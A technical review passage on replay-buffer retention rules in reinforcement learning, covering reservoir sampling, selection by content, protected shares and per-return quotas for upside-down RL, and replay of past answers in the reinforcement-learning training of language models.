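An agent that has forgotten an outcome usually needs to train on examples of it again. An unbounded buffer would still hold those examples, but memory is limited, so most methods keep only a selection. The outcomes at risk include old ones, which the agent produced often early in training but no longer does, and ones that have been rare throughout. A rule for choosing which examples to keep can protect old outcomes without protecting rare ones.

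Most of the evidence comes from value-learning agents that learn several tasks in turn. These agents stop collecting data from a task once they move to the next, much as a UDRL agent that has learned to land collects few new crashes. The comparison is imperfect because the landing agent still crashes occasionally, and because different tasks tend to involve different states, while high-return and low-return episodes of one task often pass through the same states.

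### Reservoir sampling

Once a reservoir of Z episodes is full, it accepts the nth episode with probability Z/n and discards a stored episode at random to make room. Every past episode then has the same chance, Z/n, of being in the buffer. To see why, suppose that after n − 1 episodes each one has a chance of Z/(n − 1). The next arrival removes any particular stored episode with probability

Z/n × 1/Z = 1/n

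so an earlier episode is in the buffer after that arrival with probability

Z/(n − 1) × (1 − 1/n) = Z/n

which is also the newcomer's chance. The buffer holds every episode when n = Z, so the result follows for every later n.

*Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (Isele and Cosgun, 2018) uses a method that is equivalent to reservoir sampling but easier to program. Each experience gets a random number on arrival, and the buffer keeps the experiences with the highest numbers. The numbers don't depend on an experience's age or content, so neither affects which experiences stay.

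An episode in a full reservoir after episode n is still there after episode T with probability n/T. An episode present at episode 1,000 therefore has a 10% chance of lasting until episode 10,000, whereas a first-in-first-out buffer of 100 episodes would discard it by episode 1,100. Old outcomes gradually make up less of the reservoir as their share of the agent's history shrinks.

Reservoir sampling does not help retain rare outcomes. If an outcome occurred in 50 of 10,000 episodes, a reservoir of 100 episodes contains an average of 0.5 episodes with that outcome and has a 60% chance of containing none.

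*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) tested how small a reservoir can be. Its agent, CLEAR, has a policy and a value estimate. CLEAR trained on three tasks in a 3D environment, cycling through them repeatedly for 900 million frames. Half of its training data was new and half came from the reservoir. The table shows the average reward over the whole run.

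| Reservoir capacity | Finding objects | Collecting objects in rooms | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 million frames | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| 50 million frames | 30.8 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| 5 million frames | 30.3 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| No replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |

Averages over a whole run can hide temporary losses, and the learning curves show that the agent with the smallest reservoir forgot somewhat between visits to a task. Rolnick and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the few frames it had. The other two agents forgot very little.

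This is good evidence that a small random sample can preserve old skills, but the experiment did not test rare ones. Each task made up about a third of the agent's experience, so even the smallest reservoir held more than a million frames of each. The agent also practiced each task again when it recurred.

As another safeguard, CLEAR stores the action probabilities the network gave at the time, and an extra loss penalises the network for departing from them. Without this loss and a similar one for the value estimates, the three averages fell to 28.7, 7.8 and 16.6, still far better than with no replay. A UDRL agent's ordinary training is already similar, since the agent learns to reproduce stored actions. Replay might therefore protect a UDRL agent at least as well, though the agent's targets are single actions rather than full probabilities.

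### Why a reservoir alone would not suit upside-down reinforcement learning

Once a reservoir is full, each new episode is less likely to enter it than the one before. If the reservoir holds 100 episodes, the 10,000th has a 1% chance of getting in. Rolnick and colleagues measured the effect by inserting a fourth task at different points in the cycle. When the agent trained only on replayed data, it learned this task markedly worse the later it appeared, because the new data made up a smaller share of the buffer. When half the training data was new, the timing made no difference.

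The effect on UDRL could be more serious, because the program derives its commands from the best episodes in the buffer. If the agent sets a record at episode 10,000 and the reservoir rejects that episode, the agent neither trains on it nor receives a more ambitious command based on it. To prevent this, the program would need at least a separate list of the best episodes.

In their 2018 study, de Bruin and colleagues found that a buffer that was too small hurt reservoir sampling more than any other retention rule, because the buffer's contents stopped changing before they covered the situations that arise under a good policy.

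To offset the heavy use of a few old experiences, De Bruin and colleagues reduced the training weight of any experience that the agent had replayed more often than it would have with a first-in-first-out buffer. With a reservoir, this severely hurt performance on the pendulum task and made learning less stable on the magnet task. The reservoir keeps early experiences so that the agent can replay them often, and reducing their weight largely undid that protection.

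### Choosing experiences by surprise, reward or coverage

A program can also choose what to keep by its content. Isele and Cosgun compared four ways of doing so. Each agent had a small first-in-first-out buffer for new experience and a long-term memory that ranked experiences and discarded the lowest-ranked. The rankings were as follows:

- Surprise ranks an experience by the size of its temporal-difference error.
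- Reward ranks it by the absolute value of the discounted return that followed, in which later rewards count for less.
- Distribution matching uses random numbers, which makes the memory a reservoir.
- Coverage counts how many other stored experiences lie within a fixed distance, and discards those with the most neighbours.

In the main test, a Q-learning agent drove a simulated car through five kinds of road junction, choosing at each decision whether to go or wait. It had 10,000 training experiences at each kind of junction. The agent forgot earlier junctions when its only buffer was a first-in-first-out one holding 1,000 experiences. With an unlimited buffer, it ended up performing better than separate networks that had each trained on one junction for as long.

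Isele and Cosgun repeated the comparison in a four-room grid world and on handwritten digits, where a network learned two digits at a time and finally had to recognise all ten.

| Ranking | Road junctions | Grid world | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Forgot earlier tasks | Poor | Fairly good |
| Reward | Forgot earlier tasks | Poor | Not tested |
| Distribution matching | Kept them, slightly the best | Best | Best |
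| Coverage | Kept them | Kept some | Worse than on the other tasks |

Selecting experiences by surprise probably failed at the junctions because it keeps what the network has not learned, which leaves a poor record of what it has learned. Keeping the least surprising experiences also gave poor results. Selecting for coverage did badly on the digits, probably because it is hard to define a useful distance between two images.

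The failure of reward-based selection may not carry over to best-Z buffers, because the two rules differ. Isele and Cosgun used the absolute value of the return, so a heavy penalty could rank as high as a large reward. They also ranked single steps, and they blame the failure on credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a reward. When the reward comes at the end, discounting gives the last few steps the highest rank, and the steps that led up to them are dropped from the buffer. A best-Z buffer keeps whole episodes, including the steps that led to the reward, but it discards failures however bad they are.

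Both rules share the weakness that they rank experiences by the size of their return and ignore how many similar ones the buffer already holds. If one task yields lower returns than another, its data can drop out completely, just as low returns drop out of a best-Z buffer.

Keeping surprising experiences has worked better within single tasks. On six simulated robot tasks, de Bruin and colleagues found that keeping the experiences with the largest errors gave the highest or nearly the highest peak performance. But peak performance does not show whether the agent later forgot anything, and these tasks had no noise. When the researchers added noise to the pendulum's sensors and motor, this rule favoured noisy experiences. The position readings in its training batches had about 8% more noise than those of a rule that kept the steps with the most exploration. In a UDRL agent, a similar rule might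 favour randomly chosen actions.

Distribution matching keeps few experiences of a task on which the agent spends little time, even if the task is important. Isele and Cosgun trained an agent on 2,000 experiences of right turns and then on 25,000 of crossing a six-lane road. A random sample of that history contains only 7% right turns. Coverage kept more of them, and the agent trained with it remained better at turning right while crossing the road about as well. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the problem of a rare outcome within one task.

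The digit experiment is the most relevant to UDRL in its training method, which was supervised learning. Its results suggest that a random sample also works without value estimates. But each digit has its own label, whereas a UDRL agent uses the same few actions to produce many different returns.

### Combining recent data with a protected share

Isele and Cosgun also trained an agent on the long-term memory alone. It performed acceptably, but less well than with both stores. De Bruin, Kober and colleagues had earlier aimed for a similar balance in *Improved deep reinforcement learning for robotics through distribution-based experience retention* (2016). Their method keeps the distribution of the training data between the one the current policy produces and a uniform one.

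On the magnet task, this reduced the need for constant exploration and helped the trained policy to generalise. With small buffers, it also did better than choosing data by temporal-difference error. But the program has to estimate how densely the stored data cover each region, and in their 2018 study, de Bruin and colleagues judged that this takes too much computation for anything but small problems.

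A UDRL agent could draw its commands from a best-Z buffer and add a small reservoir to supply examples of lower returns. The reservoir would still protect early episodes less as training went on. Srivastava and colleagues' LunarLander run lasted roughly 33,000 episodes, so by the end a reservoir of 100 would hold only about two of the first 600.

A permanently protected share avoids this dilution. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues tested one in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), using a simulated robot arm that had to complete four stages in order: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. The agent had already learned the last two stages perfectly and then had to learn the whole sequence.

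At first the pre-trained agent could not hammer in the nail, so it never reached the later stages, which it had already mastered. Training on the early stages still changed the network, and within 100,000 steps the agent's success rate at the final stage fell to zero. The agent relearned slowly and ended up doing no better than one trained from scratch.

To prevent this, Wołczyk and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of the pre-trained agent performing the last two stages and kept them permanently in a 100,000-step buffer. This improved the agent's performance a lot, but behavioural cloning improved it more. Behavioural cloning adds a loss for departing from the pre-trained policy's action probabilities in stored states, and with it the agent completed all four stages 80% of the time. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important parameters without using old data, helped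 less than either.

Cloning may have worked better because it acts directly on the policy. In this agent, the protected steps affect the policy only through the value estimate they train. A UDRL agent trains its policy directly on stored actions, so protected episodes would act more like the cloning loss. This experiment is therefore encouraging for UDRL, especially since the agent forgot its skills within a single task.

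Someone has to decide which behaviour is worth protecting. Wołczyk and colleagues knew which stages their agent had mastered, but they note that this may be hard to tell in other environments. They also warn that preserving a poor policy can stop the agent from improving. UDRL is less prone to this second problem because each example comes with the return it produced. Training on crashes under a command to crash does not directly teach the agent to crash when commanded to land, though it does use training time and network capacity.

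The protected data must also include the behaviour to be preserved. In the dungeon game NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues compared cloning with kickstarting, which also keeps the policy close to its pre-trained version but only in states the agent currently visits. Kickstarting struggled to preserve the agent's skill at a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon because the agent did not reach the puzzle early in training, while cloning kept training the agent on it from stored games. Kickstarting still achieved the higher overall score, about 10,600 against 7,600, so the method that best preserves a rare skill is not necessarily the best for the whole task.

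### Guidelines for choosing a rule

De Bruin and colleagues (2018) suggest starting a new control task with a buffer that keeps all experiences, because that usually gives stable learning. If performance levels off long before the run ends, a smaller buffer may work better. A reasonable starting capacity is the number of steps the agent took to reach 90% of its final performance. On the magnet task this was 84,000 steps, and further tuning halved that capacity.

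The right retention rule depends on the task:

- A first-in-first-out buffer suits tasks that need a very precise policy. It is risky when exploration declines over time, especially if several different solutions are equally good, as with the pendulum's two swing directions.
- Reservoir sampling suits tasks where the agent needs to remember its early exploration, as long as the buffer is large enough.
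- Keeping the steps with the most exploration serves a similar purpose. At high control frequencies it came a close second to reservoir sampling, but it can slow learning and limit the final performance.
- Temporal-difference error is useful for deciding what to replay, but a more stable criterion is safer for deciding what to keep, because the program can't recover discarded data if the errors later rise.

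All of this advice is meant to achieve a single high score. A UDRL agent might reach 90% of its final score with a buffer that no longer contains any crashes, so the capacity rule doesn't test whether the agent will still follow commands for low returns. The warning about unstable criteria also applies to UDRL, because any rule that discards what the network currently predicts well will discard the examples of a skill just when the agent has learned it.

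### Storing fewer steps

A buffer can keep older experience if it stores less of each episode. Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) do this for Q-learning agents in *Endpoint Replay*. A small first-in-first-out buffer holds the newest steps. As steps leave it, the program merges every ten into one entry containing the first state and action, the discounted total of the ten rewards, and the state and action that came next. Each entry ends with the state and action that start the following one.

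This chain solves a problem that arises when a value-learning agent trains on scattered single steps. The target for each step depends on the agent's value estimate for the next state. In a full buffer, that state is usually the start of another stored step, so training keeps correcting the estimate. If thinning the buffer removes that other step, the estimate may go uncorrected and its errors can spread.

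In one test, Panahi and colleagues gave learners about 100 entries from a dataset of 1,000 steps in Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles. A learner with chained entries found the correct values, but the estimates of a learner with isolated steps diverged. A third learner, which trained on observed returns rather than its own estimates, also found the correct values.

Reservoir sampling did poorly in these experiments, in both Pinball and Atari games. Earlier studies had more success with reservoirs, and the difference is only partly easy to explain. CLEAR stored whole stretches of experience, so the next state was usually in the buffer too. The pendulum has only two state variables, so a reservoir of 10,000 steps probably contains a step close to almost every state. Panahi and colleagues note that the problem may not arise when the buffer contains similar states. But Isele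 and Cosgun stored single steps from a driving task with many state variables, and their reservoir still worked well. On robot tasks with 9 to 28 state variables, de Bruin and colleagues found that reservoirs did about as well as first-in-first-out buffers unless the capacity was too small.

With a tenth of the storage, Endpoint Replay did better than a standard million-step buffer on six of 12 Atari games, about the same on one and slightly worse on five. With a fiftieth, it did at least as well on five games but somewhat worse overall. It still beat ordinary buffers of the same size.

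Saving storage does not by itself protect old outcomes. A buffer a tenth of the standard size, with 10,000 single steps and 90,000 merged entries, covers about 910,000 steps of experience, nearly as much as the standard buffer. A buffer a fiftieth of the standard size, with 10,000 of each, covers only 110,000 steps, and any outcome that has not occurred within those steps is missing from it.

The training rule also gives more weight to returns above the current estimate than to returns below it, because entries from old policies tend to understate what the agent can now achieve. In a random environment, this overweights lucky outcomes and inflates the estimated value of gambles, and Panahi and colleagues advise against the method where chance plays a large part.

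Thinning should be simpler for a UDRL agent because its training targets do not depend on estimates for the next state. A program could compute the remaining return and horizon for every step, then keep one step in ten and store ten times as many episodes in the same space. The agent would train on fewer states from each episode but a wider range of outcomes. No experiment on UDRL has yet tested whether the wider range makes up for the lost detail.

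### Favouring episodes close to the current policy

Some recent designs favour data that resemble what the agent does now. Song, Lee and Park (2025), in *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, address agents that first learn from a fixed dataset and then continue by acting. Their buffer keeps both the old data and the new, and changes only how often training uses each episode. For an episode of T steps, the sampling weight of each step is

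w = exp( (1/T) Σ log π(a_t | s_t) / λ )

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. When λ is 1, this is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the current policy gives to the recorded actions. If that mean is 0.8 for one episode and 0.2 for another, a step from the first is four times as likely to enter a training batch. With λ = 0.5, it is 16 times as likely. The program limits extreme probabilities and recalculates the weights regularly as the policy changes.

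Song and colleagues added this rule to three existing algorithms and tested them on simulated walking robots and ant mazes. They compared it with uniform sampling, with drawing half of each batch from the old dataset, and with keeping only the old episodes with the highest returns. They report that the rule improved final performance and reduced the drop in performance that often follows the switch to new data.

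The rule protects old data only while the policy still behaves similarly. Like sampling rules that favour recent experience, it trains the agent less on behaviour it has abandoned. That suits an agent with a single goal, but it could speed up forgetting in an agent that must obey many commands.

Applying the rule to UDRL would also require choosing a command, since the action probabilities depend on it. Under the agent's current ambitious command, old crashes would get little weight because the agent no longer crashes when told to land. Under each episode's own hindsight command, a crash would keep its weight as long as the network could still reproduce it. If the network began to forget how, its probabilities for the recorded actions would fall, and the program would replay those crashes less when the agent most needed them.

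### Reserving places for each range of returns

UDRL offers a more direct way to protect rare outcomes, because each episode's return already describes its outcome. Di Ventura and colleagues group episodes into buckets by return to balance how often training uses each range. But training can't sample episodes that have been removed from the buffer, so the buffer may also need a quota for each range.

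Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 LunarLander episodes. It crashed in 1,000 of them, all within the first 2,000. In another 50, spread evenly over the run, it hovered until time ran out. It landed in the rest, which earned the highest returns. The table shows the expected contents of several buffers with 100 slots each.

| Retention rule | Crashes | Hovers | Landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in-first-out | 0 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
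| Best-100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reservoir | 10 | 0.5 | 89.5 |
| Half first-in-first-out, half reservoir | 5 | 0.5 | 94.5 |
| First-in-first-out, with 10 places for a random sample of the first 2,000 episodes | 5 | 0.5 | 94.5 |
| Quota for each outcome | 33 | 33 | 34 |

The reservoir, the mixed buffer and the protected share all keep some of the old crashes. But none holds more hovers than a plain first-in-first-out buffer, because none uses the outcome to select what to keep. The quota keeps 33 of the 50 hovers.

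A quota is a form of coverage based on distance between returns instead of states. Because a return is a single number, a quota avoids the difficulty Isele and Cosgun had with images. But it ignores differences in behaviour that do not affect the return, so it would not have stopped the pendulum agent from neglecting one swing direction. Keeping a small reservoir within each range of returns would preserve some variety in how the agent reached them.

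The quota buffer's main drawback is that it leaves less room for good episodes. Landings fill about a third of it, compared with all of the best-100 buffer, so an agent that only receives commands for high returns would probably learn more slowly from it. A designer could give the top range a larger quota and still reserve a few places for each of the others.

The program may also overfit to rare outcomes if it samples every range equally from the start. In the example, the agent hovers about once every 200 episodes. Until the second hover arrives, the first would get a third of all draws. With k draws per new episode, that is about 67 × k draws, whereas a typical episode in a first-in-first-out buffer gets k in total. Drawing uniformly from the stored episodes avoids this, because a single hover is then no more likely to be drawn than any other episode.

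Equal quotas should have little effect on how an ideal learner responds to a command for an exact return, but if the command specifies a range, they would affect which returns within that range the learner tends to produce.

Quotas can also mislead methods that estimate averages to correct for luck. In the earlier safe-or-gamble task, the first 100 episodes contained 50 safe actions, five winning gambles and 45 losing ones. If the buffer had five places for each outcome, the stored gambles would average 5 points instead of 1, and gambling would look as good as playing safe. The program can correct this by counting how many episodes of each outcome have occurred and weighting each stored loss as nine losses and each stored win as one win. The average is then 50 points over 50 gambles, or 1 point each. A best-5 buffer can't make the same correction from its contents, because it has no losses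 to reweight.

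## Replayed answers in the training of language models

Language models can also learn from their own past attempts. In a common form of training, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and further training makes the good answers more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the problem plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is a complete answer. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct maths answer and 0 for a wrong one.

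Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers discards the failures and trains the model to reproduce the correct answers token by token. This is supervised learning, much like upside-down reinforcement learning (UDRL) with the single command "be correct". Policy-gradient training also uses the failures, raising the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowering that of answers that scored worse.

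### Why easy problems dominate

Suppose the model writes 20 answers to each problem and is then fine-tuned on the correct ones. A problem it solves 90% of the time adds about 18 answers to the training set, and one it solves 5% of the time adds about one. The easy problem therefore gets about 18 times the weight of the hard one, although each appears once in the list of problems.

An ideal learner with unlimited answers to both problems would be unaffected by the imbalance, because the problem is part of the input and its weight cancels, just as the weight on a return does in UDRL. A real model trains for a limited time, so the imbalance matters, but the easy problem probably has less than 18 times the influence of the hard one at first. If one parameter sets the log-odds of solving a problem, each correct answer pushes it up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the current chance of success.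 The 18 correct answers to the easy problem (p = 0.9) each give a push of 0.1, for a total of 1.8, while the single correct answer to the hard problem (p = 0.05) gives a push of 0.95. The easy problem therefore has about twice the influence, though it takes 18 times the computation if all the answers are equally long.

A simple remedy is to cap the number of correct answers per problem. The table gives the expected result for 50 easy and 50 hard problems with these success rates.

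| Cap per problem | Answers to easy problems | Answers to hard problems | Hard problems' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 50 | 5% |
| 4 | 200 | 50 | 20% |
| 1 | 50 | 32 | 39% |

Even if the program keeps at most one correct answer per problem, hard problems remain underrepresented, because 36% of them get no correct answer in 20 attempts. The program could instead make more attempts at hard problems. Collecting four correct answers would take an average of 80 attempts for a hard problem and between four and five for an easy one.

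### How GRPO scores an answer

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, compares each answer with the others the model wrote for the same problem. In its simplest form, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = r_i − p

where r_i is 1 or 0 and p is the share of correct answers in the group. If 18 of 20 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +0.1 and each wrong one −0.9. If only one is correct, it has +0.95 and each wrong one has −0.05. An unexpected success therefore has a much larger effect than a routine one.

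The mean squared advantage in a group is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the easy problem and 0.0475 for the hard one, so GRPO reduces the imbalance to about two to one. Many versions also divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which makes the mean square 1 for every group with mixed results.

When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from them. In one set of training runs described below, only 34% of groups contained both correct and wrong answers for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 49% for one with 4 billion.

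Standard GRPO discards each answer after one use, although generating the answers can take most of the training time. This waste is the main argument for replay. To reuse an old answer, the program multiplies the answer's contribution to the update by an importance weight, which is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Most versions also clip this weight to limit the size of the update.

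### Five designs from 2026

Recent designs differ in what they store and how they limit its age:

- In January, Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, proposed storing problems instead of answers. Each problem has a priority of p(1 − p), so training over-samples problems that the model solves about half the time, relative to the full list. The model writes new answers on every visit, so only the recorded success rates can become outdated.
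- In February, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Buffer Matters*, combined three sources. Each batch starts with new groups that have mixed results. Every five steps, the model also retries problems that it had solved at most once in eight attempts, and the program keeps those on which it has improved. Stored groups with moderate success rates fill any remaining space, but only if they come from the last three steps.
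- In April, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, introduced FreshPER, which favours answers with large rewards, positive or negative. It has no fixed age limit, but an answer's priority shrinks exponentially with age.
- In June, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, stored individual answers and favoured those with the largest advantages, positive or negative. The program deletes each answer after 10 training steps.
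- In October, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ReFlow*, drew answers at random, so their buffer does not deliberately over-sample any outcome. Replayed answers make up at most half of a batch, carry half the usual weight in the loss, and come from the current version of the model or the one before.

### Returning to hard problems

Fatemi tested problem-level replay on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 maths problems and 250 training steps. It nearly always scored higher than a model trained on randomly chosen problems. But when Fatemi briefly extended the runs, the scores began to fluctuate and level off.

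The sampler may have drawn from too few problems. It never reached more than 600 of the problems, because unseen problems started with a priority of 0.2. A problem with three, four or five correct answers out of eight has a priority of at least 0.23, so the sampler always chose it before an unseen one. The sampler ignored the priorities in an eighth of the batches, but this was too little exploration to compensate.

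Wan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared ways of filtering new groups. Favouring groups with success rates near 50% sped up learning at first, but keeping every group with mixed results gave a better final model. They suspect that the narrower filter removed too much variety.

Their full method did well on three kinds of task. On maths benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 56.0%, compared with 51.6% for GRPO. A method that keeps generating answers until it has enough mixed groups reached 54.2%, but needed about 2.6 times as many answers as Wan and colleagues' method. On two other tasks they also removed each of the additional sources in turn:

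| Training method | Arithmetic puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | Geometry, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.4% | 39.8% |
| Full method | 60.3% | 43.2% |
| Without retried hard problems | 47.8% | 33.8% |
| Without stored answers | 51.6% | 36.0% |

Without the retried problems, the method still replayed stored answers but did worse than GRPO on both tasks. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from generating new answers to old problems. But the full method also did better than the version without stored answers, so retried problems and stored answers may work best together. Removing either can also make batches smaller, which may explain part of the drop in performance.

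The formula printed by Wan and colleagues accepts stored groups with higher success rates as the model's average score rises, which shifts the selection from harder to easier problems. They describe the shift as going from easier to harder problems.

### How quickly stored answers go out of date

Ma and colleagues argue that language models change unusually fast during training. One update adjusts billions of parameters, and the probability of a particular token can change drastically after a few updates. Importance weights then become very uneven, so a few stored answers dominate the update. For n stored answers, the effective sample size is at most

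n × exp(−D)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the current model's outputs have moved from those of the model that wrote the answers. With 1,000 stored answers, the limit is 368 when D is 1 and 50 when D is 3. Ma and colleagues assume that D grows by the same amount at each step, which leads to their rule for the priority of an answer:

priority = (|reward| + a small constant) × exp(−age/τ)

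With their default τ of 500, the priority halves about every 347 steps. They compared this rule with ordinary training and with the same replay method without the age term. The table gives the best score reached on four of their seven main tasks.

| Task | No replay | Replay without the age term | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Competition maths | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
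| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (easier version) | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| FrozenLake, crossing a grid seen as an image | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |

Replay without the age term did worse than no replay on all seven tasks, while FreshPER did better on all seven. The best τ depended on the task. In the Sokoban puzzle, raising τ to 1,500 reduced the score to −0.90. In a text version of FrozenLake, 1,000 and 1,500 both worked better than 500.

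Yoo and colleagues found that much shorter limits worked best in their maths experiments. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, average accuracy was 16.6% with an age limit of 10 steps and 15.3% with 60. Reducing the limit from 10 steps to one barely changed the average, but pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 8 or 16 attempts, fell from 32.4% to 29.6%. By comparison, FreshPER still gives an answer 82% of its original priority after 100 steps. These studies used different tasks and algorithms, so neither provides a general age limit.

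The way the program combines old and new answers also matters. Yoo and colleagues keep every new answer from a mixed group and add half as many replayed ones. When they instead drew the whole batch from a common pool, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 23.5%, compared with 26.7% under ordinary GRPO. The tests of the age limit and of how answers are combined used one training run per setting.

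Of the four designs that replay answers, ReFlow has the strictest age limit. Tian and colleagues first found that reusing a fixed share of the previous step's answers slowed learning and lowered the final result. Their theoretical argument for a smaller contribution treats the update as a mixture of two estimates of the ideal gradient. If replayed answers supply a share a of the update, its expected squared error is at most

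(1 − a)² v_F + a² (v_R + Δ²)

v_F and v_R are the variances of the estimates from new and replayed answers, and Δ is the largest possible bias from old data. The formula assumes that the new estimate is unbiased and that the two estimates' random errors are uncorrelated. If v_F, v_R and Δ² are all 1, the best share is one third, which reduces the limit on the error from 1 to 0.67. If Δ² is 10, the best share is one twelfth and the limit is 0.92. A little replay can therefore help even when the old answers are quite biased, but too much increases the error.

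ReFlow processed up to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as existing systems and reached similar rewards. That figure includes replayed tokens, so the time needed to reach a given reward is a better measure of learning speed. ReFlow also shortened this time, but part of the gain came from better hardware scheduling.

### Repeating rare successes and rare failures

Yoo and colleagues draw each answer for replay with probability proportional to the square root of its absolute advantage. In the earlier groups of 20, the only correct answer to the hard problem gets about 19% of its group's replay draws, compared with 5% under uniform sampling, and the two wrong answers to the easy problem get 25% instead of 10%. Relative to the original groups, the buffer therefore over-samples rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones.

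The table compares this method with ordinary GRPO on five maths benchmarks, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, with replay | pass@k, GRPO | pass@k, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 11.2% | 11.8% | 21.3% | 22.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 15.9% | 16.5% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| 4 billion | 27.8% | 29.4% | 42.0% | 48.9% |

The gains in average accuracy are small. With 4 billion parameters, the gain is smaller than the standard deviation between the replay runs, though the gain in pass@k is clearer. Replay adds training computation, but the replay method was still ahead by 0.75 points in average accuracy and 2.5 points in pass@k when both methods had trained on the same number of tokens. A single run with 8 billion parameters and a smaller batch showed no gain in average accuracy.

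### Does training on successes narrow the answers?

With unlimited data, one round of fine-tuning on correct answers would remove the wrong answers without changing the proportions of the correct ones. A finite sample can miss rare methods. If 1% of the model's correct answers to a problem use an unusual method, a sample of 18 correct answers has an 83% chance of containing none of them, and training on that sample makes the method less likely in the next round. When the sample for a hard problem contains only one correct answer, it supplies only one method.

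Models can also lose earlier skills. In the coding-agent study discussed above, rewards fell on tasks that had left the training set. In the work on self-imitation in language-model agents, the variety of the agents' choices also tended to shrink too early. Wan and colleagues warn that replaying very successful answers may have the same effect, by making a model concentrate on lines of reasoning it already uses.

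Their results give some evidence against forgetting. They followed 1,000 training problems through 471 steps and found that few had a much lower success rate later. Problems that the model initially solved in all eight attempts mostly stayed near that level. The method removes groups in which every answer is correct, so these problems supplied no training signal while the model kept solving them perfectly. A behaviour can persist without direct practice, as it did in the UDRL agents that still followed commands for low returns. But the model was still training on similar maths problems, and the test did not cover other skills.

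The pass@k gains of Yoo and colleagues are also evidence against a simple account of narrowing, in which the model only becomes more consistent on problems it could already solve. That would raise its average accuracy without raising pass@k. However, pass@k counts solved problems, so it could rise even if the model used fewer different methods per problem.

In FreshPER, when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, failures have almost no priority, so nearly all the replayed answers are successes. Replay on the search task hurt without the age term and helped with it, which suggests that replaying mostly successes was not harmful in itself. But the model also trained on new answers, including failures, and none of these experiments shows what happens when a model trains on successes alone.

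### Mixing in old samples

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, from March 2026, analyses a simplified model with an old behaviour and a new one. The model already knows both, and β is the share of its outputs that show the old behaviour. If training uses only examples of the new behaviour, and the two never produce the same output, the part of the supervised loss that depends on β is

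−log(1 − β)

If none of the training data shows the old behaviour, the loss keeps falling until β, the share of outputs that show it, reaches 0, so training eventually removes the behaviour completely. If a share λ of the training data shows the old behaviour, the loss is lowest at β = λ. Making old examples 5% of the training data would therefore preserve the old behaviour in 5% of outputs.

Replay has a different role in policy-gradient training. If the training target already includes the desired share of old behaviour, perhaps through a penalty for moving away from an earlier model, training towards it preserves that behaviour on average. But once the old behaviour is rare, most batches contain no examples of it, so their updates depend only on the new behaviour.

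Suppose the old behaviour makes up 0.1% of outputs and a batch has 64 samples. The chance that the batch contains no old behaviour is 94%. If 5% of the samples come from a store of old examples, the chance falls to

(0.95 × 0.999)^64 ≈ 3.5%

To avoid changing the average update, the program gives each output y the weight

w(y) = q(y) / ((1 − λ) q(y) + λ p_old(y)) ≤ 1/(1 − λ)

where q is the current model's distribution and p_old is the distribution of old examples. The weight is bounded because the samples come from a mixture that includes the current model. The denominator is always at least (1 − λ) q(y), so with λ = 0.05 no weight can exceed about 1.05. A buffer that contains only old answers has no such limit, since the current model may often write an answer that the old model almost never wrote.

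In the example, replay makes outputs with the old behaviour appear about 51 times as often, and each has about 1/51 of the usual weight. Replay thus keeps the old behaviour in most batches without increasing its average influence on training. This kind of replay would not preserve the old behaviour if the target did not include it. According to the analysis, an objective that favours high rewards can also move all the probability to the behaviour with the higher reward if the penalty for departing from the earlier model is too weak.

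The results are mathematical, with no experiments on language models. The simplified model also has separate parameters for the two behaviours, whereas a language model uses many of the same parameters for both.

### How far the comparison with upside-down reinforcement learning goes

Fine-tuning on correct answers most resembles UDRL because both train a model to reproduce its own recorded actions. Text generation without tools or other outside interactions also has the deterministic transitions that suit UDRL, although a flawed argument can still reach the right answer by luck.

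A language model usually has no return command, however, so fine-tuning cannot use a wrong answer in the way that UDRL uses a crash. A designer could add a command by labelling each stored answer as correct or incorrect, which would turn failures into usable supervised examples. Users do not need the model to remember how to give wrong answers, but it may also forget how to solve neglected kinds of problem or how to reach correct answers in unusual ways.

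The strict age limits are also specific to policy-gradient training. Old answers cause problems there partly because their importance weights become uneven and their advantages no longer match the model's current success rate. Supervised fine-tuning uses neither quantity, and a correct answer stays correct however much the model has changed, just as an old UDRL episode stays valid in a deterministic environment.

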